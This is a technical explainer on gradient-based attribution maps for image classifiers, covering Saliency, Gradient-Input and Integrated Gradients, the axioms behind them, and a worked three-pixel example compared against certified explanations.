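# Gradient attribution maps for image classifiers: how they are computed, clipped for display and compared with certified explanations

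## Image classifiers, gradients and attribution maps

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and computes a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "dog" or "teapot". An attribution map is an array that scores each pixel or region of the picture by its importance to one of those class scores, and people mostly view it as a heatmap laid over the picture. A figure in the 2023 CVPR version of *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2022) shows five maps computed from gradients, with their extreme scores clipped for display, beside the paper's own map, which is computed from verified bounds. These bounds are limits that the network's outputs provably stay within as long as the picture changes by no more than a stated distance. The map computed from bounds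 looks cleaner than the other five.

### Pictures, class scores and gradients

A classifier receives a picture as an array of numbers. A greyscale picture has one number per pixel, often rescaled to run from 0 for black to 1 for white. A colour picture has three per pixel, for red, green and blue. VGG-16, the network behind the 2023 figure, takes colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers each. It learned its classes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs from the web. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives 1,000 categories and 1,281,167 training images for the version most researchers use.

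The last layer of the network produces one class score per class, also called a logit. Class scores can be any real numbers. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{f_c}}{\sum_k e^{f_k}}$$

Here $f_c$ is the score of class $c$, and the sum runs over all classes. With three classes and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

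Researchers usually compute gradient maps from the class score rather than the probability, because the probability also depends on the scores of every other class. The probability of "dog" can rise because the score for "cat" has dropped, even if the score for "dog" has not changed. Fel and colleagues also compute their maps from class scores, but they use the probabilities after softmax to measure how good the maps are.

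Let $f(x)$ be the score of one class for the picture $x$, and let $x_i$ be one of the numbers in the picture. The partial derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the score changes as $x_i$ alone changes. If it equals 3, increasing $x_i$ by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03. If it is negative, a small increase in $x_i$ lowers the score. The gradient is the list of all these partial derivatives. It has one entry for each number in the picture, so it can also be displayed as a picture.

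To compute the gradient, backpropagation first runs the image forward through the network and stores the value at every unit. It then applies the chain rule backward from the class score to the pixels, which gives the partial derivatives for all pixels in a single pass. The partial derivative for each pixel is a sum over all paths from that pixel to the score, and each path contributes the product of the weights and activation-function slopes along it.

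Gradients are therefore quick to compute. An alternative is to cover parts of the picture one after another and rerun the network each time, but this can take hours for a single image. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) points out this difference in speed, and also that covering a patch measures a change in the output directly, whereas the result of a backward pass is hard to relate to any particular change in the output.

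Many image networks, including VGG-16, use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. This function is piecewise linear. The other steps between the pixels and the class score are either weighted sums, which are linear, or piecewise linear steps such as picking the largest of several values. The class score is therefore a piecewise linear function of the pixels. For all pictures that switch on the same units and lead to the same picks, the score is given by the same weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. If a change in the picture switches a unit on or off, a different weighted sum applies. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) describes such models as collections of linear models, each with its own neighbourhood.

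Within one piece, the gradient is the same at every picture and predicts the change in the score exactly. It changes abruptly at the border with the next piece. The gradient alone doesn't determine how far away the border is or how steep the next piece is, and in a large network the border may be very close.

### Maps, baselines and percentiles

Ancona and colleagues define an attribution map as the attributions of all the input numbers, arranged in the shape of the input. These maps usually show pixels that raise the class score in red and pixels that lower it in blue. Many people call any such picture a saliency map, but Saliency with a capital letter is a particular method that displays the size of the gradient.

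Some methods need a baseline, a reference picture that represents the absence of information. This is usually an all-black picture. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, also list the average of the data, a picture drawn from the training set and a blurred copy of the picture itself. Their smallest example shows that changing the baseline can change the attribution even when the model and picture stay the same. Take a "picture" of two pixels, both equal to 1, and let the score be the product $x_1 x_2$, which is 1. With the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each pixel half of the score. With the baseline (1, 0), it gives the second pixel the whole score, because only that pixel differs from the baseline. Sarpong and Commey regard both answers as valid relative to their own baselines, and there seems to be no basis for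 calling either one the true answer.

A percentile is a position in a sorted list. The 90th percentile of a set of scores is the value that 90 per cent of them do not exceed. Take ten scores, already sorted:

1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 40

Nine of the ten scores are 8 or less, so the 90th percentile is 8. By the same rule, the 10th percentile is 1. Some software interpolates between neighbouring values and returns 11.2 for the 90th percentile of this list, but on a map with tens of thousands of pixels the two methods will seldom differ visibly. Maps are clipped before display because a single large score, such as the 40 in this list, can stretch the colour scale until the other scores look much alike.

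### Sensitivity, contribution and guarantee

People can read the same heatmap as showing either sensitivity or contribution. Sensitivity is how much the class score would change if a pixel changed by a tiny amount, which the gradient measures by definition. Contribution is each pixel's share of the score the image received, usually measured from a baseline.

Ancona and colleagues use an example about money to distinguish sensitivity from contribution. A linear model predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments: $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. Each dollar in the second investment returns nearly ten times as much as a dollar in the first, so the next dollar should go there. If the person puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the final capital is 115,000 dollars, of which 105,000 come from the first investment and 10,000 from the second (the paper gives 1,000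 for the last figure, evidently a slip). The second investment therefore ranks first by sensitivity but second by contribution, and both rankings are correct.

Sensitivity and contribution also have different units, as *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of networks in geoscience, points out. For an image, sensitivity is measured in points of class score per unit of brightness, or more generally in units of output per unit of input, while contribution is measured in points of class score. The entries of a gradient therefore need not add up to the class score, and in general they do not.

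In the money example, multiplying the slope by the amount turns sensitivity into contribution. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) describes the same multiplication for gradient maps in general, but there the product only estimates the change in the output, because the slope at the picture may be very different from the slope on the way from the baseline. The same paper recommends comparing sensitivity maps and contribution maps separately, which is harder when a figure shows both kinds in one row, as the 2023 figure does.

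*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* proves that, for piecewise linear models, no saliency map can satisfy both a weak local requirement and a weak global one. In the plainest version, the local requirement is that the scores in the map depend only on the linear piece in which the picture lies, as those of the gradient do. The global requirement is that the scores sum to the difference between the class score at the picture and the class score at a fixed baseline. If the local requirement holds, the sum is constant across the piece. The class score varies across the piece unless the piece is flat, so the sum cannot match the difference throughout it.

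Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, compared gradient scores with scores from methods that weight by the input. They trained a small ReLU network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that weather researchers use as a model of chaos. The network's forecasts were almost perfect, but the two kinds of score were close to uncorrelated, with coefficients between −0.08 and 0.02. Ignoring the signs raised the correlation to 0.35 at most. This is a forecasting network with three inputs, and the result probably overstates the gap for images. Some of the Lorenz variables take negative values, and multiplying a gradient by a negative input flips its sign. Pixel values between 0 and 1 don't flip the sign, but many networks first subtract an average from the pixels, which makes some values negative.

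Papers use different terms for sensitivity and contribution. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivity "local attribution" and contribution "global attribution", while Higgs and colleagues use "attribution" only for contribution. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), which is about language models, uses "saliency" for contribution, which is nearly the opposite of what the Saliency method computes. Fel and colleagues use "attribution map" broadly for a map of either quantity, so the reader has to know the method to know which one a map shows.

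Someone who has to rely on the classifier may want a guarantee that a finding holds for every nearby picture. Sensitivity and contribution don't provide this, since sensitivity concerns only changes too small to see and contribution concerns only one picture and one baseline. The standard definition of "nearby" is the perturbation ball, the set of all pictures within a stated distance of the original. If distance means the largest change at any single pixel, a ball of radius 0.1 contains every picture that differs from the original by at most 0.1 at each pixel.

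Testing individual pictures cannot settle such a question, because the ball contains infinitely many. Even a crude finite version is impractical. Fel and colleagues calculate that testing every combination of 64 segments of a picture, each either present or masked, would take more than $10^{19}$ trials. They add that failing to find a picture that changes the classifier's decision does not prove that none exists. Verified bounds require no search, because they are calculated for the whole ball at once.

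A certified explanation comes with a proof that some stated property holds throughout a perturbation ball. The property may concern the class scores, for instance that no other class can overtake "dog", or the map, for instance that a certain pixel stays among the highest-ranked. Neither proof would establish how the class score divides among the pixels. For the 2023 figure, Fel and colleagues estimated part of the bounds by sampling because VGG-16 is so large, and they state that this version gives up the theoretical guarantee.

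### A three-pixel example

A made-up class score for a greyscale picture of three pixels, each with a value between 0 and 1, is enough to show how the methods come apart:

$$f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = 2\min(x_1,\, 0.5) + 0.5\,x_2 + x_3^2$$

The picture to explain is (1, 0, 1), whose pixels are white, black and white. The baseline is (0, 0, 0), which is all black. The score is 2 · 0.5 + 0.5 · 0 + 1² = 2 at the picture and 0 at the baseline. A method that divides the score among the pixels relative to this baseline therefore distributes a total of 2 points.

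Pixel 1 is saturated. The score rises as the pixel brightens from 0 to 0.5, then stays constant. The pixel's current value is 1, and it follows from the formula that darkening it to any value down to 0.5 would not change the score. Turning it black would still lower the score.

Pixel 2 is black, so it equals the baseline and adds nothing to the present score. Brightening it would raise the score.

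Pixel 3 affects the score non-linearly. Brightening it from 0 to 0.5 adds 0.25, and brightening it from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.75, so the slope is steeper at the picture itself than along most of the path from 0.

A ReLU network could compute the first two terms exactly, since $\min(x_1, 0.5)$ equals $x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.5)$, but it could only approximate the square, using short straight segments joined together. The example is also simpler than a real classifier because each of its terms contains a single pixel. In a trained network, the effect of one pixel depends on its neighbours, as in the product $x_1 x_2$.

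## Saliency and Gradient-Input: one gradient at the image itself

Saliency and Gradient-Input each need only one gradient, computed at the image itself. Saliency displays the size of each entry in that gradient. Gradient-Input first multiplies each entry by the value of its pixel. These two require the least computation of the five methods in the 2023 figure, and the other three combine gradients from many images.

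### Where Saliency comes from

Researchers used gradients to explain classifiers before deep networks became dominant in image recognition. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) defined an "explanation vector" for a single decision. With two classes, this vector is the gradient of the probability of the positive class.

Baehrens and colleagues' smallest experiment used 150 iris flowers, each with four measurements, and a classifier that separated *Iris versicolor* from two other species. The vectors showed that *setosa* flowers differ from *versicolor* by a smaller petal area and *virginica* flowers by a larger one. A single ranking of features for the whole data set would have shown only that petals matter. The researchers also noticed that if the probability is flat around a data point, every entry in the vector is zero, so it provides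 no explanation.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to deep image classifiers, with the class score in place of the probability. They started from a linear model, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, in which the size of a weight measures the importance of its pixel. A deep network isn't linear, but a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it near the picture $x_0$:

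$$f(x) \approx f(x_0) + \nabla f(x_0) \cdot (x - x_0)$$

The gradient now stands where the weights stood. For a greyscale picture, the Saliency score of pixel $i$ is therefore

$$\text{Saliency}_i = \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x_0)\right|$$

One forward pass and one backward pass give the scores of all pixels. Simonyan and colleagues also interpreted the highest-scoring pixels as those that need the least change to affect the class score the most. They expected these pixels to lie on the object, which is a reasonable guess but doesn't follow from the formula.

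Simonyan and colleagues tested the guess by using the maps to locate objects. They estimated the foreground colours from pixels above the map's 95th percentile and the background colours from pixels below the 30th, and a segmentation program then outlined the object. This procedure had an error rate of 46.4 per cent in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. The winner, which was trained on object locations, had 29.9 per cent, and the group's own entry from the year before, also trained on locations, had 50.0 per cent. So the gradient does carry information about where an object is, but the segmentation program also contributed to this result. The group added it because the map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object.

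Each map they published was also an average of ten gradient maps, computed on cropped and mirrored versions of the picture. The averaging probably removed some of the roughness that later users of the method complained about.

### Three colour channels, one value

A colour image has three partial derivatives per pixel, but a heatmap shows only one value per pixel. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest of the three absolute values. Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, added them together. A third option is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squares. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, attribute this norm to Simonyan and colleagues, whose paper uses the maximum.

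Different ways of combining a pixel's color derivatives into one score can rank pixels differently, so two papers can both report "Saliency" for the same network and image but show different maps. Suppose pixel A has derivatives of 5, 0 and 0 for red, green and blue, and pixel B has 3, −3 and 2. The maximum absolute value is 5 for A and 3 for B, so A ranks first. The sum of absolute values is 5 for A and 8 for B, so B ranks first. The Euclidean norm is 5 for A and about 4.7 for B, which puts A narrowly ahead.

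### Why the map looks speckled

Saliency maps of ordinary networks are full of isolated bright dots. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) show one for a photograph of a gazelle and call its match with the regions a person would pick out "rough at best". Ancona and colleagues saw similar noise in other gradient-based maps, where scores varied more between neighbouring pixels than they did in maps made by covering patches of the picture.

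Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the gradient changes sharply between nearly identical images. To check, they chose a picture and one of its pixels, then moved the picture in small steps towards a copy with faint random noise added. A person could not tell the last picture from the first, and the network classified every picture along the way correctly. At each step, they plotted the pixel's three partial derivatives as fractions of the largest entry in the whole gradient, to show their size relative to the rest of the map. The derivatives changed considerably over this tiny distance.

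Such jumps are to be expected in a ReLU network, because its class score is made of linear pieces, each with a different gradient. Ordinary training rewards correct class scores on the training pictures but does not make the gradients of neighbouring pieces agree. The map therefore depends on which piece the picture falls in, and an invisible change to the picture could produce a different map. SmoothGrad responds to this problem by averaging the gradient over many noisy copies of the picture.

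The plot shows that the gradient fluctuates at one pixel in one image, but it doesn't show that this fluctuation causes the speckle. Smilkov and colleagues call their explanation a conjecture and allow for others, such as noise affecting different textures differently.

They also mention that the speckle may be a faithful description of the network, with pixels scattered across the picture being central to its decision. The map has to be faithful in a narrow sense, since the gradient is by definition the sensitivity of the class score to each pixel. The dispute is over whether these sensitivities have much to do with the decision.

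Kim, Koo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, tried to settle this with an experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They replaced the upper left corner of every training picture with a 10-by-10-pixel patch of random values and trained a network on the result. The patch held no information about the class, and test accuracy hardly changed. The Saliency maps were still non-zero on the patch, and Kim and colleagues concluded that the maps can be "untruthful".

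That conclusion is stronger than the experiment allows. In the version of the test with reported measurements, every picture had the same patch, so training did not teach the network to ignore changes in it. Altering the patch may well change the class scores, and a non-zero gradient would then be correct. The experiment does refute the common reading of heatmaps that a bright pixel must have been useful for telling the classes apart.

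Kim and colleagues attribute the speckle to irrelevant features that the network fails to filter out on the forward pass. These features leave a trace because a pixel can have a non-zero gradient only if some path from it to the class score runs through active ReLU units. They marked the object in 100 pictures and switched off internal activations at random, either on the object or on the background. Switching off the object's activations reduced the lead of the correct class much more than switching off the background's. But when they looked at the activations, the background seemed to activate the network's filters about as readily as the object did. They left the counting to later work. They also traced gradients backward through a larger network and found that small values on the background grew from layer to layer on the way to the pixels.

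### Cleaner gradients after adversarial training

Adversarial training also bears on the dispute, because it changes the network but not the formula for the map. During this training, an attack slightly alters each picture to make the network's error as large as it can, and the network learns from the altered picture instead of the original.

Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones on three collections of photographs. The adversarially trained networks' maps were much sparser and less noisy, and they followed the contours of objects. Most of the printed maps use SmoothGrad, but plain gradients led Zhang and Zhu to the same conclusion. They differentiated the logarithm of the class probability, not the class score.

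The adversarially trained networks, which gave the cleaner maps, also relied less on texture. Zhang and Zhu repainted the Caltech-256 test photographs in other styles, which destroys texture and mostly keeps shape. Of the pictures each network had classified correctly in their original form, the ordinary network still got 16.8 per cent right, and the adversarially trained networks between 19.8 and 22.5 per cent. Lower accuracy alone does not explain the difference. On the original photographs, the ordinary network classified 83.3 per cent correctly, and one trained against a strong attack only 66.4 per cent. Zhang and Zhu deliberately undertrained another ordinary network to match the lower accuracy, and it got 9.8 per cent on the same repainted-picture test.

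Margeloiu and colleagues found the same effect in plain gradients, on photographs of skin lesions in three diagnostic classes. After adversarial training, the high scores fell mostly inside the lesion, but some maps highlighted hairs or dark regions of the photograph, and some stayed noisy. The results depended a good deal on the strength of the attack used in training, and noise returned at the highest setting they show. They judged the maps by eye, as Zhang and Zhu did.

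Since the formula stayed the same, at least part of the speckle must come from the ordinary network, not the method. This gives some support to the view that the speckle faithfully reflects the network. But adversarial training directly discourages large changes in output from small changes in input, so it should clean up the gradient whether or not the speckle ever mattered to a decision. It is probably safest to read a speckled Saliency map as showing that the class score is sensitive to those pixels for this exact picture, which is weak evidence about what the decision is based on.

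### Gradient-Input

Shrikumar and colleagues presented Gradient-Input in 2016 as a simple improvement on Saliency, on the way to a method of their own. Each partial derivative is multiplied by the value of its pixel:

$$\text{Gradient-Input}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

The product estimates how much the class score would fall if the pixel went to zero, assuming the slope stays constant. The slope is constant in a linear model, so the estimate is exact there, as in the example of the two investments.

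In a ReLU network, the scores have a fixed relation to the class score. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, write the linear piece that contains the picture as

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b,$$

where $w$ is the gradient and $b$ collects the effect of all the biases, the constants that the network adds inside its layers. Summing the Gradient-Input scores gives

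$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = w \cdot x = f(x) - b.$$

If the network has no biases, $b$ is zero and the scores add up to the class score. VGG-16 does have biases, so the sum of its Gradient-Input scores generally differs from the class score by $b$, which varies from one linear piece to the next.

Kim and colleagues tested the Saliency and Gradient-Input rankings on CIFAR-10 by removal and retraining. They replaced the highest-ranked pixels of every picture with a constant, trained new networks on the altered pictures and measured their accuracy. If a ranking puts the useful pixels first, accuracy should drop quickly, leaving a small area under the accuracy curve. The area was 0.557 for Saliency, 0.556 for a random ranking and 0.541 for Gradient-Input. By this test, Saliency ranked pixels no better than chance and Gradient-Input did better. However, the differences are small,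 each point on the curve averages only three networks, and the test appeared in a paper that proposes a competing method. Some of Gradient-Input's advantage may come from pixel brightness, which directly affects its ranking.

### When three methods are one

Two other well-known methods, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT, are equivalent to Gradient-Input under certain conditions. LRP starts with the class score at the output and passes it back layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among the units that feed it in proportion to their contributions to its total. The ε-LRP variant adds a small number ε to the denominator so that the result does not become very large when the total is near zero. Ancona and colleagues study the version of DeepLIFT from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017). DeepLIFT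 also works backward, but it distributes the difference between each unit's activation for the image and its activation for a baseline.

Ancona and colleagues rewrote both methods as backpropagation with one substitution. At each activation function, ordinary backpropagation multiplies by the slope $f'(z)$, where $f$ now stands for the activation function and $z$ for its input. ε-LRP uses the ratio $f(z)/z$ instead, and DeepLIFT uses

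$$\frac{f(z) - f(\bar z)}{z - \bar z},$$

where $\bar z$ is the input to the same unit at the baseline. At the pixels, ε-LRP multiplies the result by the picture and DeepLIFT multiplies it by the difference between the picture and the baseline.

The slope of a ReLU and the ratio $f(z)/z$ are both 1 for positive input and both 0 for negative input. So ε-LRP and Gradient-Input produce the same map in any network whose only activation functions are ReLUs. DeepLIFT also produces this map if the network has no biases and the baseline is zero, because every hidden unit is then zero at the baseline and the DeepLIFT ratio reduces to $f(z)/z$.

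Sarpong and Commey list ε-LRP and Gradient-Input as equivalent only for ReLU networks without biases, a stricter condition than the one in Ancona and colleagues' proof. The difference probably comes from how the LRP rule is written. *Not Just A Black Box* includes the bias in each unit's total when it proves the equivalence, and so do Ancona and colleagues in their formula. If the total leaves out the bias, the methods agree only when the network has no biases.

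The equivalence fails for activation functions that do not pass through the origin. The sigmoid function, for example, equals 0.5 at $z = 0$. At $z = 0.01$ its slope is about 0.25, but the ratio $f(z)/z$ is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP produced no meaningful maps in such networks and concentrated the scores on a few pixels.

On a ReLU network, Gradient-Input and ε-LRP maps come from the same calculation, so it adds no evidence when both highlight the same part of a picture. Kim and colleagues left ε-LRP out of their measurements for this reason.

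### Black pixels and borrowed edges

Multiplying the gradient by the image makes the map sharper, but the sharpness comes partly from the image itself. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on gradient methods, describes the multiplication as a filter that does not depend on the model. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a border between black and white in the image can produce an edge in the map even where the gradient has none. For example, if every partial derivative in a region equals 0.1, the Saliency map is uniformly grey there. If the left half of that region is black and the right half white, the Gradient-Input map is 0 on the left and 0.1 on the right, with a sharp line between them. A viewer could easily take that line as a sign that the network had detected the edge.

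If black is stored as 0, Gradient-Input always gives a black pixel a score of 0, however steep the gradient. Smilkov and colleagues point out that it can therefore never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball. The zero is correct as a contribution measured from an all-black baseline, since the ball does not differ from that baseline, but it does not show whether the classifier used the ball.

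For many networks, software subtracts an average colour from every image before the network receives it. Zero then stands for that average instead of black, so Gradient-Input hides pixels close to that colour. A reader cannot tell from the heatmap which colour is hidden.

Ancona and colleagues accept that nobody knows how much of the map's sharpness comes from the photograph, but they defend multiplying the gradient by the input because this converts the class score's sensitivity to each pixel into that pixel's contribution to the score. That is a sound reason for a reader who wants contributions to use Gradient-Input, but it doesn't justify choosing the method because its maps look better.

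### Keeping or dropping the sign

Saliency drops the sign of the gradient. Ancona and colleagues excluded it from their comparison because a map without signs cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. Smilkov and colleagues found that whether to keep the sign depends on the images. The handwritten digits in MNIST are always white on black, so a positive gradient consistently supports the class. In ImageNet photographs, a ball may have a positive gradient if it is white on a dark background and a negative one if it is dark on a bright background. Absolute values gave them clearer maps for ImageNet.

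Ancona and colleagues and *Robust Explainability* both keep the sign in Gradient-Input. The appendix to the 2023 version of Fel and colleagues' paper appears to drop it. Its formula multiplies the image by $\lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert$, the norm of the gradient. Read literally, this norm is a single number, so the map would be a rescaled copy of the image. Fel and colleagues presumably mean the size of the gradient at each pixel.

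Even on that reading, the properties of Gradient-Input no longer hold. Take $f = 2x_1 - x_2$ at the picture (1, 1), where the class score is 1. The signed scores, 2 and −1, add up to 1, but without signs they become 2 and 1, which add up to 3. The equivalence with ε-LRP and DeepLIFT, which the same appendix mentions, also requires the signed version. We can't tell from the printed formula alone whether the code behind the 2023 figure follows it.

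### The saturated pixel

The three-pixel example has the class score $2\min(x_1, 0.5) + 0.5\,x_2 + x_3^2$ and the picture (1, 0, 1). The partial derivative is 0 for pixel 1, which is saturated, 0.5 for pixel 2 and $2x_3 = 2$ for pixel 3. The last column gives the drop in the class score when each pixel alone turns black.

| Pixel | Value | Saliency | Gradient-Input | Drop if turned black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
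| 1 (saturated) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 (black) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (curved) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Both methods miss pixel 1, which supplies half of the class score, because its gradient at the picture is zero and multiplying by brightness leaves it at zero. Gradient-Input also gives pixel 3 twice its actual effect, because it applies the steep slope at the picture's brightness to the full range down to black.

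The Gradient-Input scores add up to 2, which equals the class score only by coincidence, because pixel 1's score is one point too low and pixel 3's is one point too high. A correct total therefore does not prove that the individual scores are correct.

In 2016, Shrikumar and colleagues used a small network to show the same failure in a ReLU. With both inputs at the baseline of 0, a hidden unit has an activation of 2 and the output is 0.5. When both inputs go to −1, the unit switches off and the output falls to 0.1. The gradient at that point is zero for both inputs, although they caused the whole drop of 0.4. DeepLIFT assigns one third of the drop to the first input and two thirds to the second.

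A similar failure occurred in a trained network that read DNA sequences. A sequence belonged to the positive class only if it contained two patterns, GATA and CAGATG. In one published example, DeepLIFT gave high scores to both patterns, but Gradient-Input missed GATA. Each input is 0 or 1 for each possible letter, so Gradient-Input returns the gradient for the letter that is present, and a gradient near zero gives a score near zero. Integrated Gradients addresses the problem by collecting gradients along a path from a baseline to the input, because a pixel that is saturated at the input can still have a nonzero gradient earlier on the path.

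## Integrated Gradients: adding up gradients from a baseline to the image

Pixels can matter to the classifier's output yet have near-zero gradients because the output has saturated. To give these pixels credit, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gradually change a baseline into the image and compute the gradients at each step. They then average each pixel's gradients and multiply the average by the pixel's total change from baseline to image.

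### The formula and its total

Let $x$ be the image, $x'$ the baseline and $\alpha$ a number that runs from 0 to 1 during the fade. The score of pixel $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

With a baseline of zeros that stands for black, $\alpha = 0.3$ gives the image at 30 per cent of its brightness.

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate saturation with a network of one input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1, so the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero. From $x = 0$ to $x = 2$, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in output.

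The scores add up to the class score at the image minus the class score at the baseline. This property has the name completeness, and it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Write $g(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ for the class score at stage $\alpha$ of the fade. By the chain rule,

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)$$

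Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives $g(1) - g(0) = f(x) - f(x')$ on the left and the sum of all the Integrated Gradients scores on the right.

The original paper required only that $f$ be continuous and have a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this is not enough. Their proof also needs a limit on how fast the output can change, which ReLU networks have, and a gradient at almost every point of the path. The second condition fails for $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$ on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which runs along the boundary between two linear pieces, where no gradient exists.

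The map can also jump between pictures on either side of that crease. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives the whole score to pixel 1 at (1, 0.99) and to pixel 2 at (0.99, 1), although the difference between the two pictures is too small to see. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) proves that networks with ReLU or max steps can produce such jumps, and that there is a limit on how fast the map can change if the network's gradient varies smoothly.

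### The axioms and the claim of uniqueness

Sundararajan and colleagues argued from axioms because they did not trust experimental tests of attribution maps. If removing the top-ranked pixels lowers the score, those pixels may have mattered to the classifier, or the altered image may just be unlike anything in the training data.

The sensitivity axiom requires that if an image and a baseline differ in only one pixel and produce different outputs, that pixel receives a non-zero score. Gradient-Input violates the axiom whenever the pixel is saturated. Integrated Gradients satisfies it because every pixel that equals the baseline scores zero, so by completeness the remaining pixel's score is the whole difference in output.

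Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every input receive the same map, even if their layers differ. Gradients meet this requirement, but DeepLIFT and LRP don't, because the chain rule does not generally hold for the ratios they use in place of gradients. The 2017 paper gives an example of two small networks that compute the same function. At the input (3, 1), DeepLIFT and LRP each produce different scores for the two networks, while Integrated Gradients produces the same scores for both.

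The paper also claims that Integrated Gradients is unique. It starts from path methods, which add up slope times change in the pixel along a straight or curved route from the baseline to the image. Using a theorem from economics about sharing the cost of a project, it argues that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, completeness and two more axioms, linearity and dummy. Linearity requires that a weighted sum of two networks receive the same weighted sum of their maps. Dummy requires a score of zero for any pixel on which the function does not depend. The paper then claims that Integrated Gradients, which follows the straight line, is the only path method that preserves symmetry, meaning that two pixels with interchangeable roles and equal values receive equal scores.

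Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the first step is false as stated. In the economic theorem, costs never fall as demands rise and nobody pays a negative share, but a class score can fall as a pixel brightens, and pixels can have negative scores. Without the economic restrictions, routes that double back also satisfy the four axioms. Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the result by adding a fifth axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no pixel score below zero if moving pixels towards their values in the image never lowers the class score.

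Even the repaired result allows methods that average over several routes, such as Shapley-Shubik, which switches pixels from baseline to image one at a time and averages over every possible order. Take $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3) with a zero baseline. Integrated Gradients credits pixel 1 with the entire output of 1, while Shapley-Shubik credits each pixel with half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other is "somewhat subjective". Their practical objection to Shapley-Shubik is stronger, because it would have to average over 10,000 factorial orders for an image of 100 by 100 pixels.

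The second step also has a gap. Symmetry restricts the route only for pixels that start equal and end equal, so the route may bend elsewhere. Lerma and Lucas construct such a route, though they call it artificial and see no reason to abandon the straight line. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) have since proved corrected versions of the claim in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. One version shows that, among methods that use a single route on which no pixel reverses direction, Integrated Gradients is the only one that preserves symmetry and gives the same scores when a pixel's units change, for instance from a 0–1 scale to a 0–255 scale.

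So a defensible uniqueness theorem exists, but it takes the baseline as given.

### Computing the map in m steps

A computer replaces the integral with a sum:

1. Choose a baseline and a number of steps $m$.
2. Create the pictures $x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')$ for $k = 1, \dots, m$.
3. Compute the gradient of the class score at each picture.
4. Average the $m$ gradients and multiply the result, entry by entry, by $x - x'$.
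5. Add up the scores and compare the total with $f(x) - f(x')$.

This is a Riemann sum, and the difference in the last step is the completeness gap. If the gap is large, $m$ is too small. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5 per cent, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation network. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), which traces the concepts in a vision model back to pixels, still uses 50 to 300 steps, with a black baseline.

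Fel and colleagues used a zero baseline, $m = 100$ and the trapezoidal rule for the 2023 comparison. This rule also samples the baseline and gives the two end images half weight. Each Integrated Gradients map therefore needed about 100 gradients, while a Saliency map needs one.

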